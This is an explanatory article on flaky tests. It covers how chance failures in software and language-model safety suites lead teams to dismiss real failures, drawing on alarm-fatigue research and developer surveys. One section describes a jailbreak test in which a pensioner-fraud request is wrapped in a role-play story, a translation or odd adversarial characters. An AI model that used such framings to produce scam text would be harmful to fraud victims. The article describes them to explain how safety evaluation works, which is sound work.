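# Flaky safety tests: how unreliable results lead teams to dismiss genuine failures

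## What flaky tests are, and how a safety suite for a language model works

A flaky test is a test that can both pass and fail on the same version of the system it checks. Such tests are a common nuisance in ordinary software. They also occur in the test collections that AI developers use to look for harmful answers from large language models, the programs behind chatbots, which write text by picking one fragment (a token) after another. In both settings, flaky tests waste time, but the bigger problem is that people who have watched a test fail many times for no good reason begin to discount its failures, some of which are real.

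A software test is a short program that runs part of a larger program on a known input and compares the result with the correct one. A test for an online shop might put two ten-pound books in the basket and check that the total comes to twenty pounds. A change in one part of a program can break something elsewhere that used to work. Engineers call this a regression, and regression testing means rerunning existing tests after a change to catch it. A large project may have thousands of tests and many changes a day, so teams automate the work through continuous integration, the practice of building and testing software at every change. Building means turning the code that people write into a program that runs. One round of building and testing is called a build, and it is green if everything passed and red if something failed.

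A failing test often stops work. At Google, every test of a project had to pass before an engineer could submit a change, and again before the project could be released to users (Micco, *Flaky Tests at Google and How We Mitigate Them*, 2016). Such rules assume that an unmodified test either always passes or always fails on the same code, an assumption stated in *An Empirical Analysis of Flaky Tests* (Luo, Hariri and colleagues, 2014). If that holds, a new failure points to the latest change. A flaky test can both pass and fail on the same code, so its failure may not indicate any problem.

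The same flaky test can produce both flaky failures and genuine failures, which causes much of the confusion about flakiness. A flaky failure comes from chance or the test environment rather than a fault in the system under test. A genuine failure comes from a real fault in that system, even if the fault appears only occasionally. A false alarm is any reported failure not caused by a real fault in the system. False alarms include flaky failures, but also the failures of a test that fails on every run because its "correct" answer is out of date. A dismissed failure is a genuine failure that people or tools treat as a false alarm.

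### Where flakiness comes from

Luo and colleagues searched the change records of the Apache Software Foundation, which hosts a large family of open-source projects, for the fragments "intermit" and "flak". They inspected 201 changes that probably repaired a flaky test and could name the cause in 161. Five kinds of cause matter most here:

- Waiting on slow operations (74 of the 161). A test for the database HBase started a server, paused for two seconds and then checked that the server was online. When the server took longer, the test failed. The developers cured it by making the test wait until the server answered, with a limit of three minutes.
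- Concurrency, which means that several strands of a program run at once and get in each other's way (32 cases). In the data software Hive, one strand could be reading through a shared table of settings while another strand changed it, and the program then stopped with an error.
- State left behind by other tests (19 cases). In Hadoop, one test wrote a file that several other tests then read. The tool that ran the tests guaranteed no particular order, so a reading test that happened to come first found no file and failed.
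- Network dependence (10 cases). Ge and Zhang (2026), in *Understanding and Detecting Flaky Builds in GitHub Actions*, collected error messages of this sort from a popular continuous-integration service. A typical one reports that the build could not download a component from another server.
- Randomness (4 cases). One test drew a random one-byte number and failed only when the number was exactly 0. If all 256 values are equally likely, that happens about once in 256 runs.

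The mix of causes depends on the software. In *Flaky Tests in a Large Industrial Database Management System*, Berndt, Bach and Baltes (2026) sorted 559 reports of repaired flakiness in SAP HANA, a database with millions of lines of code. The most common causes were concurrency (23%) and exceeded time limits (16%). These percentages are approximate because language models did most of the sorting, and their agreement with human labels was decent but not close to perfect (0.63 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance agreement).

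### When an intermittent failure is a real bug

The two-second pause in HBase was a mistake in the test, but the error in Hive came from the product itself, which read a shared table unsafely. A customer could presumably have run into the same error, so the flaky test had found a real bug.

Three studies traced between 6% and 22% of flaky test cases to bugs in the product. In the sample of Luo and colleagues, 38 of the 161 repairs changed the product as well as the test, and 94% of those repaired a bug in the product, which makes about 36 bugs, or 22% of the classified cases. For *Understanding Flaky Tests* (2019), Eck, Palomba and colleagues asked 21 developers at Mozilla to classify 200 flaky tests that they had fixed themselves. The developers traced 34% of the concurrency cases to the product, along with 15% of the cases in which a program failed to release memory or some other resource.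 They attributed nearly all the other cases to the test, so the product was at fault in roughly one case in ten overall. Berndt and colleagues attributed 36 of 559 reports, or 6%, to defects in the database itself. This figure is probably too low, because each report received only one label, and a timing fault inside the database could easily have been labelled "concurrency".

So the test causes the flakiness more often than the product does, but the product's share is too large to ignore. All three studies covered only flaky tests that somebody had fixed, so they would miss a bug behind a test that everyone had learned to ignore. Companies may not know how many flaky tests hide real bugs either. Google (2016), in what seems to be its own reply to a reader under Micco's post, said it kept no accurate count of flaky tests that were masking bugs in the code.

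The label "flaky" can also be wrong. Eck and colleagues had to drop 24 of the 248 cases that the Mozilla developers returned because the failures were not intermittent. A colleague who monitored the builds had marked them as intermittent, but the developer who came to fix them found a failure that happened every time. Truly intermittent failures can come from the product itself, and Listfield (2017) warns in *Where do our flaky tests come from?* that ignoring the test in that case means ignoring a bug that users will meet.

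### How common flaky tests are

The most quoted figures come from Google and are now ten years old. Micco reported in 2016 that about 1.5% of all test runs gave a flaky result and that almost 16% of the company's tests were flaky to some degree. When a passing test began to fail, a flaky test was involved about 84% of the time.

A year later Listfield counted 63,000 tests with a flaky run in a given week, out of 4.2 million, which is under 2%. The two Google figures are consistent if Micco's 16% covers any flakiness over a longer period, though he did not state the period. In Listfield's week, 0.5% of small tests were flaky, compared with 14% of large tests, which typically exercise a whole system at once.

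Micco had earlier told Luo and colleagues that flaky tests caused only 4.56% of Google's 1.6 million daily test failures, which seems inconsistent with the 84%. The most likely explanation is that a test broken by a code change fails on every run until someone fixes the code, adding to the daily total each time. The 84% covers only cases where a passing test starts to fail. It is more relevant to a study of dismissed failures, because engineers have to decide whether to investigate each new failure.

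Later figures come from other companies and use other units. GitHub's *Reducing flaky builds by 18x* (2020) reported that about 9% of changes to its main code base early that year had at least one failed build because of a flaky test. Atlassian's *Taming test flakiness* reported that flaky tests caused as much as 21% of past failures in the main build of one part of Jira, its work-tracking product, and about 15% in another part, wasting more than 150,000 hours of developer time a year. Both companies were describing a problem they had built a tool to solve, so they may have given their worst figures the most prominence.

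Ge and Zhang followed 1,960 open-source projects from September 2023 to August 2024 and examined 52,610 builds that someone had chosen to rerun. In 67.73% of them, at least one part of the build both failed and succeeded on unchanged code, and just over half of the projects had at least one such case. Flaky builds made up only about 0.7% of the nearly five million builds they collected, but this is a minimum, because flakiness can be seen only when a build is run more than once. In *Cross-Project Flakiness*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied OpenStack, a family of cloud-computing projects, and found that flaky tests shared between projects affected 55% of 649 projects. They also found 1,105 tests that were flaky in some projects and stable in others, so whether a test is flaky depends on where it runs as well as on the test itself.

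*A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers* (2022) cites scientific studies that found between 0.5% and 1% of all tests to be flaky. That share is small, but flaky tests persist. Luo and colleagues found that most of the flaky tests they studied had been flaky since they were written, and that repairs came after 388 days on average.

### The arithmetic of a large suite

A few flaky tests can make many builds fail, because each test runs in many builds. *Root Causing Flaky Tests in a Large-Scale Industrial Setting*, a study from Microsoft, found that a small number of distinct flaky tests caused a substantial percentage of failing builds.

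Suppose that a suite has *n* tests, that each fails falsely with probability *p* on any run, and that the tests fail independently of one another. The suite is green only if all of them pass, which happens with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The chance of at least one false failure is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

If a suite has 1,000 tests and each fails falsely once in 1,000 runs, each test would seem very reliable to its owner. But the probability that all of them pass together is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.37, so the suite fails falsely in about 63% of runs. To reduce that to one run in twenty, each test would have to fail falsely only about once in 19,500 runs. Micco reported that 1.5% of test results at Google were flaky, and estimated that a project with 1,000 tests would therefore see about 15 fail. By the same formula as above, all 1,000 tests would pass in only about one in 3.7 million runs at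 that rate.

The formula assumes that flaky tests fail independently, but *Systemic Flakiness* (2025) found that they tend to fail together, mainly because of network trouble and unstable outside services. A real suite with the same average number of false failures will therefore have fewer red runs than the formula gives, with more failures in each.

### A jailbreak test from start to finish

A safety suite is a fixed collection of tests for harmful behaviour in an AI system. It usually includes red-team tests, in which a person or a program plays the attacker. A jailbreak test is a red-team test that tries to get a model to answer a request its developer trained it to refuse. The following example uses invented numbers.

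The test begins with a harmful request from a fixed list, such as a request for a text message that would trick a pensioner into giving up a bank password. The model would normally refuse if asked plainly, so the test adds an attack, which rewords the request or surrounds it with other text to make a refusal less likely. The attack might be a story about a novelist who needs the swindler's exact words, a translation into a language that the model has seen little of, or a string of odd characters that another program has found by trial and error. The test then sends the request and attack to the model together as the prompt.

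The model's answer may be a refusal, a polished fraudulent message, or something in between, such as a scene in which the swindler sends a text too clumsy to fool anybody. In the online shop, comparing two numbers was enough to determine a pass or a fail. Here the test needs a judge, which is a model, a person or a classifier (a program that sorts its input into set categories) that labels the answer as harmful or safe. The judge typically works from written instructions about what counts as harmful, and two judges can disagree about an answer like the clumsy text.

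The suite repeats this for every request on the list. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests for which the attack obtains an answer that the judge labels harmful. If there are 500 requests and the judge labels 15 of the answers harmful, the rate is 3%.

The final step is the release gate, a rule that blocks a release when test results cross a stated threshold. If the rule blocks any rate of harmful answers above 2%, it blocks this version of the model. A developer could also set the gate to compare the new version with the old one, or to block on a single harmful answer in an especially dangerous category. Under the 2% rule, this version would pass with five fewer harmful labels, so the release can depend on how many of the 15 answers a reviewer working under deadline dismisses as flukes.

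### Why "it failed once" means something different here

The shop's total must be twenty pounds every time. If it comes to nineteen on one run in fifty, either the shop or the test has a fault, which an engineer can in principle find and remove. Randomness, however, is normally part of how a language model works. At each step the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. A seed is the number that starts a random process, so the same seed should give the same draws. One different token near the beginning can turn a refusal into a full answer. A single pass or fail is therefore less useful than the per-prompt failure rate, which is the probability that one prompt gets a harmful answer on a single try.

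If a model gives a harmful answer to a prompt about once in every fifty tries, a suite that tries the prompt once will pass it about 98 times in 100. When the test fails, an engineer used to ordinary software will rerun it, very probably see it pass, and blame the failure on flakiness. The test is flaky, but the failure is genuine, because the model still gives harmful answers to that prompt at the same rate after the rerun.

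A single failure can therefore reflect how the system under test behaves, but it can also be a false alarm if the judge labeled a harmless answer harmful. Ordinary software faults also affect results. A dropped connection can leave an empty answer, which a poorly written scoring program may count as safe.

In conventional testing, the usual remedy for randomness is to remove it. Eck and colleagues found three flaky tests of this kind at Mozilla, and the developers fixed all three by replacing the random call with a reliable number generator. Luo and colleagues advised varying the seed between runs but controlling it so that a developer can reproduce any single run. A safety team can use these methods to investigate a failure, but they are less useful for deciding whether to release a model, because users will run it at the finished product's settings and with fresh random draws each time.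 Setting the temperature to 0 does not guarantee a consistent answer either. Berndt and colleagues used that setting when they asked three leading models of 2025 to identify the cause of the flakiness in each of their SAP reports, five times per model. They accepted a label only if at least four of the five answers agreed, and in up to 12% of the reports a model's answers did not meet that threshold.

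## Why people stop responding to alarms that are often false

When a test fails, somebody has to decide whether the failure is worth investigating. Nurses make similar decisions about heart monitor alarms, and air traffic controllers about collision warnings. Psychologists have studied such decisions for decades. Much of their research concerns alert fatigue, in which people respond less to alarms after many that needed no action. This is partly a reasonable reaction to the low chance that an alarm is real, so urging people to pay more attention is unlikely to fix it.

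### Skill and readiness to act

Signal detection theory is a mathematical account of how well a person or a device picks out a signal from background noise. For a test that checks code changes, it distinguishes four outcomes:

- Hit: the change is faulty and the test fails.
- Miss: the change is faulty and the test passes.
- False alarm: the change is sound and the test fails.
- Correct rejection: the change is sound and the test passes.

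The detection rate is the share of faulty changes that set off the alarm, and the false alarm rate is the share of sound changes that do. People easily confuse the false alarm rate with the share of alarms that are false, which can be far higher.

The theory also separates skill from readiness to act. Suppose that a detector gives every change a score for how suspicious it looks. Faulty changes tend to score higher than sound ones, but the two groups overlap. Sensitivity, written *d′*, is the distance between the average scores of the two groups, in standard deviations. The criterion, written *c*, is the score at which the alarm goes off. It is measured from the midpoint between the two averages, so a negative value means that the detector raises alarms readily. If the scores in both groups follow normal curves of equal width, then

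*d′* = z(*H*) − z(*F*) and *c* = −½ [z(*H*) + z(*F*)],

where *H* is the detection rate, *F* is the false alarm rate, and z turns a proportion into the matching number of standard deviations on a normal curve.

Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, used a simulated factory alarm that caught 80% of the bad products and went off for 40% of the good ones. That gives a sensitivity (*d′*) of 1.09 and a criterion (*c*) of −0.29. Raising the criterion to 1 at the same sensitivity would cut the false alarm rate to about 6%, but the alarm would catch only about a third of the bad products.

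Two engineers may be equally good at telling a real test failure from a flaky one, yet one opens the log of nearly every failure while the other opens very few. A team tired of a flaky suite can therefore miss more real faults without losing any skill, because its members now want stronger evidence before they look.

### Why a good detector can produce mostly false alarms

Positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of alarms that are genuine. It depends on the detector, but also on how common real faults are. Let *b* be the share of changes that are faulty. A change is faulty and sets off the alarm with probability *bH*. It is sound and sets off the alarm with probability (1 − *b*)*F*. Those are the only two ways to get an alarm, so

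PPV = *bH* / [*bH* + (1 − *b*)*F*].

If 100 of 10,000 changes are faulty, a test suite that detects 90% of faults raises 90 genuine alarms. If it also fails on 5% of the 9,900 sound changes, it raises 495 false alarms, so only 90 of its 585 alarms, or about 15%, are genuine. With a false alarm rate of 0.5%, the false alarms drop to about 50 and the genuine share rises to about 65%.

| Faulty changes | Detection rate | False alarm rate | Genuine share of alarms |
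|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 5% | 15% |
| 1% | 100% | 5% | 17% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.5% | 65% |
| 1% | 64% | 0.5% | 56% |
| 0.5% | 90% | 5% | 8% |

Catching every fault barely helps, because the false alarms come from the much larger group of sound changes. In the fourth row, the team reaches the lower false alarm rate only by requiring more evidence before an alarm, and detection falls from 90% to about 64% under the normal-curve model. To get the 65% in the third row, the team has to make the tests better at telling faulty changes from sound ones, for example by repairing flaky tests.

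As the last row shows, if a team becomes more careful and halves its faulty changes, its alarms will be less trustworthy than before, even though the tests haven't changed. This happens with alarms for any danger that becomes rarer. *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* (Getty, Swets and colleagues, 1995) points out that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have a low PPV, because the dangerous condition is usually so rare.

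Large suites make it less likely that a red build comes from a faulty change. In the earlier example of 1,000 tests, about 63% of runs had a false failure. If 1% of changes are faulty, fewer than 2% of the red builds come from a faulty change, even if the suite catches every fault.

### When ignoring an alarm is reasonable

Suppose that investigating an alarm takes *k* hours, and that ignoring a genuine one leads to *L* hours of repair work later. Investigating saves time on average if *L* is greater than *k*/PPV, where PPV is the share of alarms that are genuine. When 15% are genuine, *L* must be more than about 6.7 times *k*. An engineer who needs an hour to investigate therefore does better to ignore the alarm if a missed fault, such as a misspelt menu, might take less than 6.7 hours to fix later.

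Whether an alarm is worth investigating depends on how much harm a missed fault would do, as well as how often the alarm is false. If missing a fault that leaks customers' bank details would do as much harm as losing 1,000 hours of work, an hour's investigation is worthwhile even when only one alarm in 500 is genuine. The person who decides whether to investigate may also not be the one harmed. The engineer gives up the hour, while the customers suffer the leak, so a choice that suits the engineer can be bad for everyone else.

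Manzey and colleagues similarly think it can be rational to ignore alarms with a low positive predictive value (the share of alarms that are genuine). This holds when nobody can check whether an alarm is genuine and misses are not dramatically more harmful than false alarms. For power plants and aircraft, where misses are far more harmful, they would require operators to respond to every alarm. Airline pilots already have to follow such a rule for the system that warns them of other traffic.

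### What people do in experiments

The psychologist Shlomo Breznitz wrote the best-known book on the subject, *Cry Wolf* (1984). In his experiments, he threatened volunteers with an electric shock, cancelled the threat and then threatened them again. They were less afraid the second time. Later researchers mostly measured what people did in response to an alarm, usually while they also had to attend to another task.

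Getty and colleagues paid people for accuracy on a tracking task and for responding quickly to warnings. People responded quickly when the warnings' positive predictive value (PPV), the share that were genuine, was high, and mostly slowly when it was low. In between, response times fell into a fast group and a slow group. According to Manzey and colleagues, the change came between a PPV of 39%, where quick responses still predominated, and 25%, where they did not. Getty and colleagues judged people's strategies, including responding slowly to unreliable warnings, essentially optimal for the bonuses and penalties on offer.

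In *Human Probability Matching Behavior In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms that were genuine 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the alarm's reliability. When only a quarter of the alarms were genuine, for example, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The rest responded to all alarms or none.

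Matching means responding to alarms at the rate they prove genuine. It is a poor strategy when all the alarms look alike, though it may feel like a responsible compromise. If 30% are genuine and a wrong response does as much harm as a wrong dismissal, a person who ignores every alarm makes the right decision 70% of the time. A person who responds to a random 30% is right only 58% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7) and still misses seven genuine alarms in ten.

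The most detailed evidence comes from four experiments by Manzey and colleagues, with a total of 256 students. The students ran a simulated chemical plant, ordering supplies by mental arithmetic while an alarm system checked the quality of each container of product. They had five seconds to send each container back for rework or let it pass. The researchers used the same detector throughout and varied only how common bad containers were, so the share of alarms that were correct (the PPV) ranged from 10% to 90% across five groups. Each student first practised on 100 containers and then saw the alarm's true error rates.

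In the first experiment, the students had no way to check an alarm. By the second half, those whose alarms were genuine 10% of the time responded to about 16% of them, and those whose alarms were genuine 70% or 90% of the time responded to nearly all. Although these averages suggest that students matched their response rate to the share of genuine alarms, individuals behaved very differently. Among the 35 students whose alarms were genuine half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90% of them, another 16 responded to some and ignored others, and three responded to practically every one. A software team's average response rate could likewise hide the fact that some members had stopped looking at test failures altogether.

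The second experiment added a check that took about eight seconds and always gave the right answer. The cry-wolf effect nearly disappeared. Even when 90% of alarms were false, the students checked most of them, and nobody in the two groups with the least reliable alarms ignored more than 90%. Students in those groups made the right decision on 95% to 98% of alarms. They did better than students with far more reliable alarms, who trusted them and often skipped the check. But checking took time, and students for whom at least half the alarms were false completed about 61 supply orders on average, compared with about 75 in the first experiment.

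Raising the time for a check to about 14 seconds made little difference, but adding a third task in the fourth experiment had a larger effect. Students whose alarms were genuine 10% of the time went back to ignoring most of them, and three out of 12 ignored more than 90%. A heavy workload can evidently undo much of the benefit of a good check.

The students were paid volunteers in sessions that lasted well under a day, and the penalties for both kinds of mistake were small and equal, so the percentages are unlikely to apply to a professional team. The effect of checking probably applies more widely, but it depends on the quality of the check, which was perfect in this experiment. Engineers usually check a failed test by running it again, and a pass on the second try does not prove that the first failure was false.

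### Hospital monitors

The best-known field evidence comes from hospitals. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues stored every alarm from the monitors in five adult intensive care units for 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound. The researchers put the rate of audible alarms at 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

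Four nurse scientists then examined 12,671 alarms for six kinds of disturbed heart rhythm. They compared the heart trace with other signals such as blood pressure and judged 88.8% of the alarms false. (That figure covers only these rhythm alarms, not all 2.5 million.) Patients can trigger a rhythm alarm by brushing their teeth. Even true alarms often required no action. Of 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast rhythm, 93% were for episodes too short to need treatment.

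Drew and colleagues counted alarms but did not measure how staff reacted to them. They describe a death that brought the subject to public attention in 2010. A patient's monitor had sounded several low heart rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death. The explanation is plausible, but a single case cannot show how often this happens.

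Bonafide, Lin and colleagues (2015), in *Association between exposure to non-actionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, used video from a children's hospital to measure how quickly nurses responded to alarms. They classified alarms by whether they called for any action, rather than as "true" or "false", because studies use those words differently. Nurses who had recently had more non-actionable alarms from a patient took longer to respond to that patient's later alarms. Alert fatigue could explain this, but so could a busy shift, which can both bring more alarms and slow nurses down. The researchers called the work exploratory and acknowledged that their sample was too small to adjust for several such factors together.

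The group followed it with a larger study, whose main figures appear in *Study: These factors impact nurse response time to bedside monitor alarms* (Becker's Hospital Review). The researchers recorded 551 hours of care for 100 children by 38 nurses. Of 11,745 alarms, 50 needed action, about one in 235, and the adjusted median response time was 10.4 minutes. *Video analysis of factors associated with response time to physiologic monitor alarms* (2017), a summary on the US government patient-safety site AHRQ PSNet, presents the results as a reason to tackle alarm fatigue.

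The ten-minute response time is less worrying given that the monitors went off about 21 times for each hour of video. A nurse who hurried to every alarm would have had little time for anything else. Response times also varied with factors such as whether the child was receiving complex care, so the nurses were probably using what they knew about each patient to decide which alarms could wait. This works as long as their knowledge is right, but it gives less protection to a child who gets worse while everyone considers them stable.

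### Security analysts and the meaning of "false"

Analysts in companies' security operations centres read the alarms that software raises about possible break-ins. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) surveyed 20 people who work in these centres and interviewed 21 from seven centres. In the survey, 14 people agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives (false alarms) and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts overwhelming and four did not.

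The 99% in the title is one analyst's description of the alarms at one centre, and it covered two kinds of alarm. Some were not caused by any security event. Many more were what another analyst called benign triggers, where the tool correctly recognised a pattern that had an innocent explanation. For example, one customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an attack alarm. The analysts could not switch the alarm off because a real attack would look the same.

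*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) found that security analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. The analysts may have been using the term only for alarms caused by a malfunctioning tool, in which case they could say this and still spend most of the day closing alarms that need no action. It makes little difference to the person reading a useless alarm whether it comes from a broken tool or from a working one that lacks information about the business.

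An alarm that analysts ignore can be about a real attack. In 2013, a newly installed security tool at the American retailer Target detected the software that thieves were using to steal customers' card details. Analysts in Bangalore passed the alarm on to colleagues in Minneapolis, who took no action. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the Minneapolis team may have been sceptical of the tool. Their study recorded what analysts think of their alarms, but did not count how many real attacks the analysts had dismissed.

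### Air traffic controllers, who kept responding

The clearest evidence against a general cry-wolf effect comes from air traffic control, where a conflict alert warns a controller that two aircraft are on course to pass too close to each other. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control*, used radar records to reconstruct what happened around 497 such alerts at five facilities. Of these alerts, 47% were false. Facilities with more false alerts did not have more missed or late responses to true ones, nor did they have more aircraft passing too close to each other. Controllers had often begun to act before the alert went off.

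The result deserves weight because it comes from professionals doing work on which lives depend. It also fits the laboratory findings better than it first appears to. About half of the alerts were true, a far higher share than among hospital alarms. The controllers were continuously watching the aircraft on radar, so they could check an alert at a glance and often did not need it. However, five facilities are a small sample for detecting a trend, so the study could have missed a modest effect.

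The reliability of conflict alerts varies from place to place. Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008), in *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, estimated that 62% of conflict alerts were a nuisance at centres that handle aircraft en route and 44% at those that handle traffic near airports. For warnings that an aircraft was flying too low, the en-route figure was 91%. Experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from an 11-month period at a West African control centre and classified 313 as false, according to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024). The controllers whom Wickens and colleagues studied had far lower false-alarm rates.

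Counting ignored alerts doesn't prove fatigue. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control* found that controllers didn't respond to most alerts, but many of the alerts were very brief. A controller who ignored a brief alert may have judged it correctly. To find dismissed failures, a researcher has to know which alarms were genuine, which Wickens and colleagues determined from the radar tracks.

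Wickens had earlier found the opposite in a laboratory study with Colcombe, *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting* (2007). Student pilots did a task like flying while a cockpit display warned them of other aircraft. As the display gave more false alerts, the students complied with it less and did the flying task better. Together, the two studies suggest that false alarms do the most harm when people rely on the alarm for information and have another task to do. An engineer working to a deadline with a one-line failure message is in a situation more like the student pilots' than the controllers'.

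### Static analysis tools

The closest case in software is static analysis, in which a tool examines a program's code without running it and warns about likely bugs. The same engineers read these warnings and test results, under the same pressure to finish their own work. A static analysis tool normally gives the same warning every time it examines the same code, so any distrust of it comes from useless warnings rather than flakiness.

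In *A Few Billion Lines of Code Later* (2010), Bessey, Block and colleagues described what they learned from selling a bug-finding tool to companies. In their experience, having more than 30% false warnings easily caused problems. Users began to ignore the tool, and real bugs got lost among the false reports. Users who distrusted the tool also tended to label complicated bugs they did not understand as false positives, which lowered their trust further and made them quicker to reject the next warning. One user dismissed a warning that a loop would never run, insisting that every loop runs at least once.

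These are a vendor's recollections, not a controlled study, and a vendor has some incentive to think its customers are wrong. But they do show a weakness in any false alarm rate based on users' own labels. When users who distrust the alarms dismiss a real bug as a false alarm, the apparent false alarm rate rises and seems to confirm their distrust.

Bessey and colleagues responded by aiming for fewer than 20% false positives in their established checks. They usually chose to give fewer false warnings rather than find more bugs when they could not do both. Google set a stricter limit, described in *Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018). A check may comment on code under review only if fewer than 10% of its warnings are "effective false positives", meaning warnings after which the developer takes no positive action. Developers can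 click a button to report a useless warning, and the team that runs the system can switch off a check that attracts too many complaints. The overall rate of effective false positives was just under 5%. Google's standard for checks that stop a program from being built is that they should essentially never be wrong.

Google deliberately defines a false positive by how developers respond to a warning, not by whether the tool was technically right. A false warning counts as a success if it leads a developer to tidy the code, and a warning about a real bug counts as a false positive if the developer doesn't understand it. This is a good measure of whether developers will keep reading warnings, and it pushes the people who write checks to explain problems clearly. But it also means that Google may switch off a check that finds real bugs because developers keep dismissing its warnings.

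The limit is also hard to meet. If 1% of changes are faulty and a check detects 90% of them, it must fail on no more than about one sound change in 1,000 for at least 90% of its alarms to be genuine. Many checks could meet that standard only by missing more bugs. This is often acceptable for a warning about untidy or fragile code, since reviewers and tests may still catch the problem later. It is much less acceptable for the last check before a release, because any fault it misses goes straight to the users.

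## Evidence that developers dismiss genuine test failures

Genuine failures that developers dismiss as flakiness are hard to count because the records don't show which dismissals were mistakes. The fault may surface months later with no visible link to the test that caught it. Researchers have therefore mostly asked developers what they do, though one study compared test failures with the crashes that users later reported.

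### What developers say about their own habits

*Surveying the Developer Experience of Flaky Tests* (Parry, Kapfhammer and colleagues, 2022) reports 170 responses to a questionnaire posted on Twitter, LinkedIn and a regional business forum. Respondents rated eight statements about the effects of flaky tests from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree), with 2 meaning "agree". One statement was that flaky tests make "you" more likely to ignore failures that might be genuine. Its average rating was 2.32 among people who encountered flaky tests at least monthly and 1.96 among the rest, so both groups broadly agreed with it.

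The gap of 0.36 was the largest between the two groups on any of the eight statements. Parry and colleagues compared only the averages and did not run a significance test. The first group had about 94 respondents and the second about 75. If the standard deviation within each group was 0.85, a plausible assumption for a four-point scale, the gap was about 2.7 standard errors. Chance alone would produce a gap that large on at least one of eight statements in roughly one survey in twenty. The difference is therefore probably real, but a second survey would help confirm it.

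A general tendency to complain about flaky tests doesn't explain the gap between the two groups. People who often encountered flaky tests agreed slightly less than the others that such tests reduce confidence in testing (2.18 against 2.25), and both groups gave the same rating (2.63) to the statement that flaky tests hinder continuous integration.

The direction of causation is less clear. Frequent flaky failures may lead people to ignore red results, but a team that ignores red results will also leave its flaky tests unrepaired and so encounter more of them. Respondents who encountered flaky tests at least monthly reported taking no action more often than other respondents (1.40 against 0.91, where 1 means "rarely" and 2 means "sometimes") and attempting repairs less often (2.23 against 2.64). Both could be happening, each making the other worse.

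Respondents with at least 13 years in software agreed about as much as the others that flaky tests lead them to ignore failures (2.21 against 2.11), but they took no action somewhat more often (1.41 against 1.01). They may be better at recognising harmless failures, or just more used to them.

### Rerunning without looking

Developers who rerun a failed test without reading the error message are treating the failure as probably false, though few would describe themselves as ignoring it. For *A Survey on How Test Flakiness Affects Developers*, Gruber and Fraser asked 335 professionals how often they saw this and five other consequences of flaky tests, on a scale from 0 (never) to 4 (always). Of the respondents, 102 worked for the carmaker BMW and 233 came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies.

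| Consequence of flaky tests | BMW | Prolific | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasted developer time | 2.73 | 2.32 | 2.44 |
| Failures rerun without analysis | 2.54 | 1.89 | 2.08 |
| Wasted computing resources | 2.54 | 1.65 | 1.91 |
| Passes rerun in case they hide a bug | 1.54 | 2.00 | 1.86 |

Gruber and Fraser concluded that developers worry more about losing trust in test results than about the computing resources that reruns use. The ratings support this only loosely. Respondents rated how often each consequence occurred, not how much it mattered, and the BMW group gave the same score to unexamined reruns and wasted computing. Wasted developer time scored higher than either.

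Across the whole sample, people were more likely to distrust a failure than a pass (p < 0.001), but this effect came from the BMW participants. The Prolific participants reran passes slightly more often than failures, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

Gruber and Fraser suggest that the BMW developers distrusted failures more because they saw flaky failures more often. Of the BMW developers, 96% used continuous integration, compared with 33% of the Prolific group, and 76% said that flaky tests very often or always hindered them in merging changes into the shared code. This makes them the better guide to a team whose test results can block a release. However, the evidence of strong distrust comes from one company, whose teams volunteered for the survey.

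Eck and colleagues asked 121 developers to describe their main problems with flaky tests in their own words. In 88 of the answers, developers complained that a test is no longer fully reliable once it becomes flaky. They raised this themselves, which makes it a better sign of what bothers them than agreement with a prepared statement would be. But distrusting a test isn't the same as dismissing its failures, and Eck and colleagues say only that developers may start to disregard the results and so miss an actual failure.

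Their respondents also described how a genuine failure can go uninvestigated even when nobody judges it false. Intermittent failures often have lower priority than permanent ones, and developers have to find time, and sometimes get a manager's permission, to work on them. A developer may therefore suspect that an intermittent failure is real but never investigate it.

All three surveys relied on volunteers, who may be more troubled by flaky tests than the average developer. That would exaggerate the problem. On the other hand, developers can't report that they dismissed a real failure if they never learned it was real.

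### Product bugs mistaken for flaky tests

For *A Qualitative Study on the Sources, Impacts, and Mitigation Strategies*, Habchi, Haben and colleagues (2021) interviewed 14 practitioners for about 40 minutes each. An engineering manager at a music company and a staff engineer at a software-tools company both said that developers sometimes dismiss a failure as flaky when the product is at fault.

A third participant, a researcher with 35 years of experience, showed the confusion in her interview when she gave failures caused by memory problems as an example of flaky tests. Asked how her team detected them, she replied that "they appear when they are in the customer premises". After a customer complained, she had rerun the relevant test many times and reproduced the bug. The test's results did vary, but its failures were caused by a real fault. Her account does not establish that the test had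 failed before the product shipped, so this may not have been a dismissed failure, but it does show that an experienced developer can classify a customer's bug as a flaky test.

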